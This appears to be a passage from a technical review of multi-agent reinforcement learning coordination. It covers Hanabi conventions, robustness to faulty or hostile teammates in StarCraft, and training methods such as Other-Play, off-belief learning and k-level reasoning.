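The damage depends on what the partner does wrong. A strong Hanabi team loses about one point if one player always acts late on colour hints, but agents that share their conventions but make mistakes can lose most of their games outright. In other cooperative tasks, agents cope much better with faulty or hostile teammates if they trained with some, and the best of these agents also do well when nothing goes wrong.

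### Stopping a player from acting on hints

Fukushima and Puphal tested what happens when players know a convention but don't follow it. They used agents from five levels of off-belief learning, a training method described in the next section. Level-1 agents learned to read hints literally, and level-5 agents rely most on conventions. A level-5 agent often plays a card as soon as its partner names the card's colour. Based on the hint's literal content alone, 41.1% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% do.

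In the experiment, whenever a level-5 agent was about to make such a play, a program blocked it and the agent made its next-best move. Every version of the test used the same 1,000 shuffles. With no plays blocked, the team averaged 24.10 points.

| Blocked plays | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| One player's immediate plays after a colour hint | −0.92 |
| Both players' immediate plays after a colour hint | −2.03 |
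| All plays, immediate or later, of cards known only from colour hints | −5.77 |

Normally, the players play about ten cards a game in immediate response to a colour hint. Blocking both players from doing so therefore lowered the score by roughly 0.2 points for each of these cards, even though they broke the convention every time it applied.

The agents lost so few points because hints don't expire. If Alice says "red" and Bob is blocked from playing the red card at once, his network still has the hint in memory, and he can play the card on his next turn. The share of plays that relied on an earlier hint rose from 34% to 66%, and these plays failed no more often than before. The delay alone could explain the lost points. When the program ruled out the later plays as well, the hints were largely wasted, and 40% of the replacement moves were discards.

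Blocking one player also had little effect on the other player's use of hints. The blocked player's convention gap fell from 22.0 to 15.5 percentage points, while the partner's fell only from 20.6 to 20.1.

Blocking any common play disrupts a team, so a lower score alone doesn't prove that a convention matters. Fukushima and Puphal therefore ran a control in which the program blocked plays at random, equally often and regardless of hints. When they sorted plays into narrower categories, the one that contributed most to the convention gap made up 12.6% of all plays. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, and random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. Only the 0.12-point difference was specific to the convention, and its uncertainty range includes zero.

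Blocking the top eight categories together cost 1.84 points, compared with 0.77 for the sum of the eight separate blocks. With one category blocked, the agents could still use the same hint in another way, usually by playing the card a turn or so later. The joint block removed several of these alternatives at once. A partner who ignores one rule may thus do little harm, while a partner who ignores several related rules does more than the individual costs suggest. (The agents had no chance to adjust to the blocks. With retraining, they would probably lose less.)

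All these tests delay or remove plays, and none makes Alice give a false hint. A late play leaves Bob's beliefs correct, but a false hint gives him a wrong belief that he may act on at once.

The nearest evidence in the same paper comes from pairing a level-5 agent with a level-1 agent, whose colour hints don't reliably mean "play this". The level-5 agent kept playing the hinted cards, and 13.3% of those plays failed. Its conventions hurt the pair, which averaged 19.33 points, compared with 21.09 for two level-1 agents.

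But a level-1 partner uses hints differently throughout the game, so this is not a test of slips either. A direct test would make a level-5 Alice name the wrong colour at a set rate, then measure how the team's score changes as that rate increases.

### Mistakes that add up

Agents can share every convention and still fail together. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate people in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They had each network play with copies of itself, then trained the networks further in self-play with a penalty for drifting away from the imitated behaviour.

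| Agent | Games scoring zero: imitation only | After further training | Average score: imitation only | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, first | 11.42% | 0.10% | 19.6 | 22.55 |
| Two players, second | 17.70% | 0.04% | 19.0 | 22.97 |
| Three players, first | 75.82% | 0.34% | 5.2 | 20.88 |
| Three players, second | 66.02% | 0.20% | 7.3 | 21.21 |

On average, the three-player imitation agents scored zero in 70.92% of games, and further training cut this to 0.27%.

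The imitation agents played well in the games they survived. The first three-player agent averaged 5.2 points overall but scored above zero in only 24.2% of games, so it averaged about 21.4 points in those games. The second averaged about 21.5 in the games it survived. After further training, both averaged about 21 across all games. The games they survived before that training may have had easier shuffles, but most of the improvement clearly came from no longer losing all three lives.

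Dizdarević and colleagues explain that imitation generalizes poorly to situations absent from the training games. A mistaken play can put the team in an unfamiliar position, where the network is more likely to make another mistake. The sample of games they released has no score below 13. If the full collection is similar, the networks were trained on very few games that went badly wrong, so they had little chance to learn how people recover.

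Further training made the agents play slightly less like people. The two-player agents' accuracy at predicting people's moves fell by 3 and 8 percentage points, but after the training they almost never lost a game outright.

Every player in these self-play games was the same network, so the scores don't show whether teams lost lives by giving bad hints or by misreading them. When one of the further-trained agents joined two imitation agents, the median score was at least 17 in every combination, so the team survived at least half of those games. Teams of three imitation agents survived only 24% to 34% of the time. One steadier player can therefore help a team survive many more games, but many others still ended at zero, which kept the average well below the median.

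Agents that trained together can fail even when nobody interferes with them. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting positions where this is likely. Agents with a shared reward should roughly agree on how much reward the team can still earn. If one agent's best estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them is wrong, and their actions may not fit together.

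In most of the configurations tested, starting positions with large disagreements exposed more failures than those found by random or genetic search. But the tests count any unusually low reward as a failure, so some of these cases may involve one agent playing badly rather than two agents miscoordinating.

### Practising with random faults

If unfamiliar situations cause much of the damage, adding faults to training could reduce it. The easiest fault to simulate is a teammate that stops working. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) tested teams of five data-collecting drones in which each drone could fail after any time step. As failures became more likely, a policy trained with a fixed number of drones succeeded much less often, while one trained with varying numbers kept a high success rate.

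A drone that drops out gives no misleading signals. A teammate that stays in the game and takes wrong actions is closer to Alice's slip. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested such teammates in six StarCraft II battles, where each agent controls one unit and the team must defeat the computer's units. They compared training methods under four conditions:

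- No interference.
- Random faults, in which a random unit takes a random action at a random moment.
- Single-target attacks, in which an attacker makes one unit at a time take a harmful action.
- Wolfpack attacks, in which an attacker first disrupts one unit and then, for the next three steps, the units most likely to come to its aid.

Several of the training methods also use attackers. RARL trains the team against attackers that adapt to its current policy. RAP switches between several attackers so the team doesn't prepare for only one. ROMANCE, by Yuan and colleagues (2023), uses a more varied set of single-target attackers, and WALL uses Wolfpack attacks. The table gives average win rates in percent.

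| Training | No interference | Random faults | Single-target attacks | Wolfpack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| With random faults | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| RAP | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Training with random faults helped in every condition and did not reduce performance in normal play. Because the faults continued throughout training, unlike the exploration that most agents phase out, the team never settled on a policy that works only with flawless teammates.

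The same recipe would work poorly in Hanabi because, as with exploration, a random move is rarely a convincing false hint. If Alice again has 20 legal moves and makes a share η of her moves at random, the error rate that matters to Bob is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\eta/20}{1-\eta+\eta/20}$$

To give Bob practice with an error rate of 0.05, Alice would have to make about half her moves at random (η ≈ 0.51), and the team would lose most games before he learned anything useful. Corrupting only her hints would make more sense, for instance by having her sometimes name the colour of the card next to the one she means. Bob's network would also have to receive only the hint she gave, which rules out the Simplified Action Decoder.

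### How a hostile teammate does damage

A hostile teammate can mislead others without sending any explicit signal. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes StarCraft battles of four units against three, in which one of the four was hostile but could not shoot its teammates. In one battle, the hostile unit advanced towards the enemy, and two half-health units fell back, as they would if an ally were coming to help. Their retreat exposed a badly wounded teammate, which the enemy eliminated immediately. In another, the hostile unit walked away and two others followed it, leaving the last one to face three opponents.

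These agents had no agreed code, but they had learned in training to treat a teammate's movement as meaningful. The hostile unit exploited this, just as a hostile Alice would exploit "red".

Cooperative agents also tend to help a teammate in trouble, and Wolfpack attacks exploit this habit. The attacker picks the first unit at random and makes it take the action with the lowest estimated value for the team. It then estimates which other units would change their behaviour most in response, and makes those units take harmful actions too. These attacks cut the win rate of ordinarily trained teams from 98.7% to 39.4%, although the attacker could interfere in at most eight steps of a battle.

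WALL exposes the team to these attacks throughout training. In a battle that Lee and colleagues examined, the units still under the team's control learned to back up and protect the disrupted ones, and the team won.

### One defence, step by step

The method of Li and colleagues trains agents to judge whether a teammate is hostile and to act on that judgement. They call a hostile or malfunctioning agent "Byzantine", a term for a component that may fail in any way at all. The training works as follows:

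1. Before each episode, the program decides who is hostile. Half the time nobody is. Otherwise it picks one agent at random, and that agent stays hostile until the episode ends.
2. A separate policy takes over the hostile agent's actions. It learns to make the team's reward as low as possible. The other agents don't know whether there is a hostile agent or which one it is.
3. Each agent has a belief network, which reads what the agent has seen so far and estimates the probability that each teammate is hostile. The program knows the right answer during training and uses it to correct the network.
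4. Each agent's policy receives this estimate as an extra input, so it can cooperate with a teammate that seems honest and guard against one that doesn't.
5. The hostile policy gets more updates than the team does. In StarCraft, the team learns only in every fifth round, so it always faces an attacker that has had time to find its current weaknesses.

After training, the team's policy and belief networks no longer change.

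Let θ record which agent, if any, is hostile, and let $H$ be what an agent has seen so far. The team's policy is π, the hostile policy is $\hat\pi$, and $V_\theta$ is the reward the team can expect. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\left[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\right]$$

The inner minimum assumes that a hostile agent does its worst. The expectation weights that outcome by the probability the defending agent assigns to it, given the evidence $H$. Earlier defences, as Li and colleagues interpret them, used a fixed probability $p(\theta)$ instead of $p(\theta \mid H)$, so their agents took the same precautions with every teammate, however it behaved.

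A small game shows why an agent needs evidence about its partner. Two players each choose between two actions over many rounds. In one state they score if their choices match, and in the other if their choices differ. An agent should be predictable with an honest partner but choose at random with a hostile one, because random choices score half the time whatever the partner does. An agent that can tell the partners apart can switch between these policies.

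To test the defence, Li and colleagues trained a new attacker against each agent in the finished team. The team's reward stayed close to the highest possible under attack in this game, in a food-collecting task and in the StarCraft battle. The defence did as well as a version that was given the hostile agent's identity. Without an attacker, it performed about as well as MAPPO, the standard method it builds on.

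They also tried milder problems, including a teammate that acted at random and one whose observations contained noise, an attack taken from Lin and colleagues (2020). Averaged over all the problems, the defence earned 25% more reward than the other methods in StarCraft and about 6% more in each of the other two tasks. It coped with the noisy observations although it had never trained with them. Such noise affects the rest of the team only by changing what that teammate does.

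The tests allowed only one hostile agent per episode, and it could not change sides. Li and colleagues prove that agents with updated beliefs eventually do at least as well as agents with fixed ones, but the proof relies on beliefs converging on the truth. A hostile partner could prevent this by behaving exactly like an honest one until a single bad move would decide the game. A game of Hanabi may also end before Bob has seen enough to judge his partner.

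Another defence prepares agents for losing contact with each other. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeatedly split the team into two groups during training. They measure how much each part of an agent's observation depends on the other group's actions, then hide the most dependent parts. In one StarCraft example, this makes all seven teammates invisible to an agent. They also change some actions to stop the groups from coordinating. Agents trained this way outperformed those trained with earlier defences under a range of attacks and when some teammates were missing.

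### Does worst-case training make agents too cautious?

Li and colleagues argue that agents become too conservative if they train as though every teammate might be hostile, since an attacker is unlikely to control all the teammates. In the payoff table from the earlier example of Selten's test, Bob makes the safe choice if he prepares for the worst, and he gets 7 points. If Alice is honest and slips 2% of the time, the risky choice would get him 9.2 points on average, so he loses an average of 2.2 points each time by playing safe.

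The StarCraft results partly support this argument. Without interference, teams trained against an adversary using RARL won 92.5% of battles, compared with 98.7% for ordinary training. With random faults, they did no better than ordinary teams, winning 78.0% compared with 78.6%. But RARL's results varied widely between training runs. In one battle, its win rate without interference averaged 84% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points. This looks more like one or two failed runs than a team that always plays too safe.

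Strong attacks can stop a team from learning. Li and colleagues had to weaken the attacks in M3DDPG, a rival method, because its agents never learned to cooperate when the attacks were larger.

WALL is the best evidence on the other side. It also trains against harmful actions, yet it had the highest win rate both without interference and with random faults. Its attacks are limited in number, and the first victim is random. When Lee and colleagues always attacked the unit whose disruption would hurt most, the trained team was generally less robust, because it met less varied problems. In a battle with eight units, letting the attacker disrupt four helpers instead of three made learning deteriorate. Worst-case training seems to work when the team can still win and the attacks vary. (The researchers tuned the attack settings for each battle, which may flatter WALL. Its lead under random faults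 and single-target attacks is more convincing than its lead under the attack it trained on.)

Caution would probably hurt performance more in Hanabi than in StarCraft. Most of these StarCraft teams win nearly every battle when nobody interferes, so playing slightly worse would hardly change their results. StarCraft units can also protect themselves from a bad teammate while still fighting alongside it. In Hanabi, Bob's main protection against false hints is to rely only on their literal content, and the earlier comparison of two-player agents suggests that this lowers the score by about three points a game.

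An honest partner who occasionally errs is a harder case for a defence based on suspicion. Suppose a hostile Alice gives a false hint at every opportunity, while an honest Alice does so at rate ε. If Bob initially gives probability $p$ to her being hostile, then after one false hint he should believe that

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{false hint}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

In a two-player team trained on Li and colleagues' schedule, an honest agent has a hostile partner in a third of episodes. With $p = 1/3$ and ε = 0.02, a single false hint makes Bob 96% sure that Alice is hostile. If only one real partner in a thousand is hostile, the correct probability is about 5%. Bob would stop trusting a good partner after her first slip and lose the benefit of her hints for the rest of the game. Li and colleagues' tests would not have revealed this problem because their faulty teammates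 misbehaved throughout the episode.

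## Can agents be trained to avoid conventions that a stranger would not share?

Agents can be trained to avoid conventions that a stranger would not share, but avoiding all of them lowers their scores. Other-Play, a training method, removes conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, such as a special meaning for "red", but leaves other arbitrary conventions in place. Off-belief learning, another method, can produce agents that use no conventions, which lowers their Hanabi scores by about three points a game. It can then add conventions step by step, and separate training runs produce the same ones, but the resulting agents again depend on a partner who shares those conventions.

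### How Other-Play works

In self-play, one team may learn to say "red" to mean "play your newest card" while another learns to say "blue". Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play so that training rewards neither convention. The method uses relabellings, which rename parts of a game without changing its rules or rewards, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi.

Let $\Phi$ be the set of all relabellings of a game. If $\pi^2$ is the second player's policy, $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the same policy after relabelling $\phi$ has swapped the names. Self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play maximizes the average score with a randomly relabelled partner:

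$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

The lever game from the first section shows how Other-Play differs from self-play. Nine levers are each worth 1 point if both players pull the same one, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Relabelling can swap the nine levers with one another but must leave the tenth unchanged. An agent that always pulls lever 3, one of the nine, scores 1 point in self-play. Under Other-Play, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the agent scores an average of 1/9, or about 0.11. An agent that pulls the tenth lever scores 0.9 under either method, and Other-Play agents learned to pull it.

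Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected score of two strangers who use the same kind of policy but picked their labels independently. Other-Play therefore trains agents for the situation in which self-play agents fail. Hu and colleagues also prove that if two designers cannot agree on labels and one uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

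In Hanabi, the training program randomly relabels the colours separately for each player at the start of every game. When Alice says "red", Bob's network may receive "yellow", and all the red cards look yellow to him. The hint still correctly identifies his cards of that colour, because the colour's name and the cards change together. But the agents can't use a convention such as "red" meaning "play your newest card", because Bob cannot tell which colour Alice named.

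Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to two versions of the Simplified Action Decoder, one of which also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable.

| Training | With a copy | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

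Other-Play barely lowered the agents' scores in self-play. It worked best with the simplest networks, where agents from different training runs cooperated almost perfectly. With larger networks, the agents' strategies varied more between runs.

The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same shuffles, the Other-Play team did better 15 times, tied twice and did worse three times. These averages include points from games that ended on a third misplay, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Under the standard rules, those games would score zero.

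A stranger's agent might also have been trained with different code. Wolski and colleagues compared eleven implementations of Other-Play in Yokai. They varied details such as the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights and the number of network layers, and trained each version eight times. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from another.

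This is encouraging, but one team made all the versions by altering its own program, and it excluded eleven others whose agents scored too low in self-play. Programmers working independently might disagree about something more basic, such as which relabellings a game allows.

### Which conventions survive relabelling?

Other-Play removes only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. In Hanabi, only the colours are interchangeable, so *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) defines the game's symmetries as the 120 colour permutations. The ranks are not interchangeable because players must build each stack in order. An agent trained with Other-Play can therefore still give each rank an arbitrary meaning.

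An agent trained with Other-Play can still learn an arbitrary convention if it gives all five colours the same meaning. One such agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours cannot disrupt this convention, because the hint means the same thing whichever colour the player names. This agent was the worst partner in its group, and without it the group's average cross-play score rises from 15.32 to 18.28.

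More sensible conventions can clash too. Hu and colleagues report in their paper on off-belief learning that most Other-Play agents ask for a play by naming the card's rank. One of the twelve original runs, however, produced an agent that names the colour instead. Both conventions treat the colours alike, so Other-Play does not steer agents towards the same one. A later group of Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 points with a partner that favours rank hints and 4.05 with a partner that favours colour hints.

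The designer must also list the relabellings, which can be hard to find in a complicated game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) lets agents search for relabellings that preserve the scores of good self-play teams, whether or not they leave the whole game unchanged. Agents that found their own relabellings cooperated better with partners from other training runs than Other-Play agents that were given the game's exact symmetries. The broader search may have found arbitrary choices that the exact symmetries miss.

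### How off-belief learning treats the past

A self-play agent uses the same policy to interpret its partner's past actions and to predict future ones. In off-belief learning, the agent instead interprets past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen them, but expects everyone to follow $\pi_1$, the policy it is learning, from now on.

As before, $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen and $\tau$ is the full course of the game. $P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$ is the belief that would be correct if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ so far. The value of the player's position is

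$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\, V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$$

The probabilities on the right depend only on $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is what the team would earn by following $\pi_1$ from that point. Each action has a value $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)$ of the same kind, and the agent chooses actions with probabilities

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a' \mid \tau^i)/T\right)}$$

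The temperature $T$ is a small positive number. A smaller $T$ makes the agent favour the best action more strongly, but equally good actions always get equal probabilities.

At the first level, $\pi_0$ chooses legal moves at random, so if Alice says "red", Bob learns almost nothing beyond the hint's literal content. In the example from the first section, he gives his red card a one-in-three chance of being a 1, and he waits for more information if the penalty for a misplay is large. Hu and colleagues prove that, as $T$ approaches zero, off-belief learning yields the best possible policy for players who rely on literal content alone, when $\pi_0$ ignores all private information.

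Alice can still plan around Bob's next move. She may tell him that a card is red and later that it is a 1, because she expects him to play it once he knows both. The method therefore drops the perfect-teammate assumption when an agent interprets past moves, but keeps it when the agent predicts future ones. If Bob forgets the first hint, the plan fails and Alice has wasted a hint token.

The full version of the cat-or-dog game shows why an agent needs this combination. As before, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can use the lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

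| Alice's choice | If Bob reads her choice as random but then acts sensibly | If Bob acts at random |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lamp | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Remove the barrier | 5 | −4.83 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, Bob learns nothing from the lamp, so he declines to guess. Removing the barrier lets him guess correctly, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. Off-belief agents chose this option, and every pairing of ten separately trained agents scored 5, whereas self-play pairs scored +10 or −10. In the last column, the agent expects future behaviour to be random as well, so it ends the game.

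### Why separate runs agree

In self-play, the meaning of an action depends on the team's policy, and the best policy depends on what actions mean. Many combinations of policy and meanings are consistent, so separate runs can settle on different ones. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by training agents to interpret past actions as if they were chosen by $\pi_0$, a policy fixed before training starts.

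Hu and colleagues prove that any starting policy $\pi_0$ and any $T > 0$ determine exactly one policy $\pi_1$. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last move, the agent's belief depends only on $\pi_0$, so each action has a fixed value, and the formula above turns these values into one set of probabilities. On the move before that, the belief and the probabilities for the last move are both fixed, so each action again has a fixed value. Since the game has a maximum length, repeating this step eventually reaches the first move.

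The argument requires players to act in turn. Suppose two players simultaneously choose A or B and score a point if they match. They have no past action to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either choice. A designer can get around this by having the players move in order and hiding the first move from the second player, who then assumes that the first player followed $\pi_0$. But the order can affect the result, so two designers would have to use the same order.

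Agents with the same policy can still score badly, as they do when this fix is used in the lever game with a random $\pi_0$ and $T$ close to zero. The second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random. Each of the nine better levers is then worth 1/10 × 1 = 0.1, and the tenth is worth 1/10 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the second player picks among the nine at random. The first player expects this and does the same, so they match one time in nine. Two separately trained agents do as well together as either does with a copy of itself, but both pairings average only 0.11, while Other-Play would average 0.9.

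The proof also describes an exact calculation, which real training only approximates. In the cat-or-dog game, separate runs of off-belief learning began to differ at higher levels. Some situations rarely came up, and small errors in one level's beliefs grew in the next.

### Training with imagined hands

To find $\pi_1$ in Hanabi, the agent has to learn from positions that good players reach while interpreting the moves that led there as if $\pi_0$ had made them. Hu and colleagues do this with imagined hands:

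1. They train a belief network on games played by $\pi_0$. The network learns to predict a player's own hand from what the player has seen.
2. The current version of $\pi_1$ then plays ordinary games with copies of itself.
3. On each of Bob's turns, his network chooses an action as usual. The program also draws an imagined hand for him from the belief network.
4. The program tries Bob's action in a copy of the game where he holds the imagined hand. Alice responds there according to $\pi_1$.
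5. Bob's network adjusts its estimate for the action towards the result in the imagined game. The real game continues with his real hand.

If $r'_t$ and $r'_{t+1}$ are the rewards from Bob's action and Alice's response in the imagined game, and $\tau'_{t+2}$ is what Bob has seen there by his next turn, the target in step 5 is

$$r'_t + r'_{t+1} + \max_a Q(a \mid \tau'_{t+2})$$

Suppose Alice starts saying "red" only when Bob holds a red 1. In the real games, playing the hinted card would then always succeed. But Bob learns from an imagined card, which is a red 1 only as often as the hint's literal content implies. In the example, he therefore learns that the play works one time in three. He never learns to trust Alice's habit, so she gains nothing by keeping it.

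Hu and colleagues point out that simply giving an ordinary self-play agent the literal probabilities as an extra input wouldn't stop it from developing conventions, because it would still learn from real outcomes.

The method needs a simulator that can continue a game from an imagined position. This is easy in Hanabi, where the belief network only has to supply a player's own hand, but it could be much harder in a task with more hidden information.

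### What each level adds

Researchers can repeat the procedure, so that level 2 interprets past actions as if level 1 had chosen them, level 3 interprets them as if level 2 had, and so on. The table compares the first four levels with Other-Play in two-player Hanabi. The human proxy is a network that imitates the play in games from Board Game Arena.

| Agent | With a copy | With other runs | With the human proxy |
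|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |

The best ordinary self-play method averaged 24.27 points with the same training system, so level 1 lost about 3.4 points by doing without conventions. Level 1 still did better with the human proxy than Other-Play did.

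Level 1 is not especially cautious. Both colour and rank are known for more than 60% of the cards it plays. For another 28%, only the rank is known, which is often enough, for instance when a 1 of any colour would fit. It also gives so many hints that it runs short of hint tokens. Late in the game, if the team has lives to spare, it sometimes plays a card whose colour and rank are both unknown.

Higher levels build conventions from level 1's habits. Level 1 tries to identify a playable card to its partner as soon as possible, so it names either the colour or the rank first, depending on which is more likely to help immediately. The order therefore carries information about the card. Level 1 doesn't use this information, but level 2's belief network learns it from level 1's games. Level 2 can then act on it, and level 3 can build on what level 2 does. Every run starts from the same random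 policy, so the runs tend to develop the same conventions.

These conventions work better with some strangers than with others. From level 1 to level 4, the average score with a partner that favours colour hints rose steadily from 13.21 to 21.78. With a partner that favours rank hints, it rose from 10.83 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 at level 4. With the human proxy, even level 4 scored about four points less than the 21.01 the proxy scored with a copy of itself.

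Agents no longer need off-belief learning to score well with partners from separate training runs. The self-play agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with a large entropy bonus averaged 24.45 in such pairings. The advantage of off-belief learning is that it lets a designer choose how much an agent infers from its partner's choices.

### How k-level reasoning differs

K-level reasoning also builds a series of agents from a random policy. Level 1 learns the best response to a random partner, level 2 learns the best response to level 1, and so on. Each agent assumes that its partner has played one level below it so far and will continue to do so.

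At level 1, a k-level agent averages only about 4 points with a copy of itself, compared with 20.92 for off-belief learning. The k-level agent has no reason to give useful hints because it expects its partner to ignore them.

Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning while developing Other-Play, but it produced poor cross-play scores. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports much better results from training all the levels at the same time. Adding an agent that learns the best response to a mixture of the levels improved the scores further.

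| Training | With a copy | With other runs | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| All levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| All levels, plus a best response to the mixture | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

When the levels were trained one after another, each agent adapted too closely to the already trained agent one level below it. A level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all three lives in 0.4% of games with its training partner and in about 20% with the others. In more than 90% of those losses, its network had given the fatal play a positive value and every safe alternative a negative one. These estimates make no sense, which suggests that the agent was in situations it had never encountered in training.

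Training the levels together avoids most of this problem. Because the partner keeps changing, the agent sees a wider range of situations and is less likely to learn one partner's conventions. The share of games lost with unfamiliar level-4 agents fell to 0.6%.

It isn't clear whether the best k-level agent or off-belief learning works better with people. Cui and colleagues report that, when paired with their human proxy, the k-level agent scored 16.59 points and level 4 of off-belief learning scored 16.00. But Hu and colleagues report 16.76 for level 4 with a proxy trained on a different number of games. K-level reasoning has a practical advantage because it needs neither a list of symmetries nor a simulator that can start from imagined positions.

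### Higher levels trust their partners again

The convention gap, the predicted misplay rate minus the observed one, makes it possible to measure how far each level moves beyond literal content. Fukushima and colleagues calculated it for five levels of off-belief learning, each playing 1,000 games with a copy of itself. (The gaps come from unrounded rates.)

| Level | Predicted misplays | Observed misplays | Gap (points) |
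|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher-level agents choose plays that look riskier if the hints are taken literally, yet they misplay less often than level-1 agents because they infer more from their partner's choices than from the hints' literal content.

Most of the increase comes from one convention, playing a card immediately after a colour hint. According to Fukushima and Puphal, these plays make up 40% of level 5's plays and account for 75% of its gap. By level 5, the agent is therefore close to making the perfect-teammate assumption again, although other runs share its conventions. The method does not prepare it for a partner who names the wrong colour by accident.

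Level 1 does not make this kind of mistake, but it makes others because it ignores its partner's choices. When it played with level 5, its plays of unhinted cards failed 19.5 percentage points more often than the literal information predicted. Its overall success rate was still close to the prediction, because these were only 4% of its plays and its plays of hinted cards succeeded slightly more often than predicted.

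Level 1 also misplayed unhinted cards more often than predicted when paired with a copy of itself, by 13.9 points for the newest card and 9.8 for older ones, so the level-5 partner was not the only cause. The likely explanation, as for people with AI partners, is that good partners hint useful cards first, so unhinted cards are worse than they look. Level 1's design leads to this mistake because the agent treats its partner's silence as random.

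### The convention no level learns

None of the five levels learned to use the finesse the way people do. In the two-player version of this convention, a player gives a hint about one card to tell their partner to play a different card from an agreed position. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases on hanab.live in which a person played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal information alone, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

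People played a card right after a colour hint about a different card in 2.6% of their plays, compared with 0.3% for level 5. The convention gap for these plays was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. A second set of human games showed a similar difference. In more common situations, people and the higher levels were much more alike, and people were not clearly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

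Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may rule out the finesse because of how it builds its levels. Suppose level 1 never hints one card to get another played. Level 2 then learns that such a hint reveals almost nothing about the other card, so Bob doesn't play it. Alice gains nothing by giving the hint, so level 2 doesn't develop the habit either, and level 3 starts from the same position. Each level can strengthen a signal that the level below already sends, but it can't easily start a convention that works only if both players adopt it at once.

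That explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, the restriction that stops agents from inventing private codes also stops them from inventing some useful human conventions, which people share by teaching them to one another.

### When beliefs fail on unfamiliar play

Off-belief learning also depends on a belief network that works in situations unlike the ones it trained on. At level 1, the network learns from random play, which scores close to zero, but it must then sample possible hands for an agent that scores about 20. Its training games may all have been shorter than that agent's games. The finished agent faces a similar problem when a new partner's moves lead to unfamiliar positions.

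In *Off-Team Learning* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. To improve the belief network, they follow real games played by the agent one level up. At each step, the network samples a possible hand, the older policy makes a move in the resulting hypothetical game, and the outcome becomes a new training example. The network therefore trains on positions from the stronger agent's games while still learning which hands those positions would imply if the older policy had produced them.

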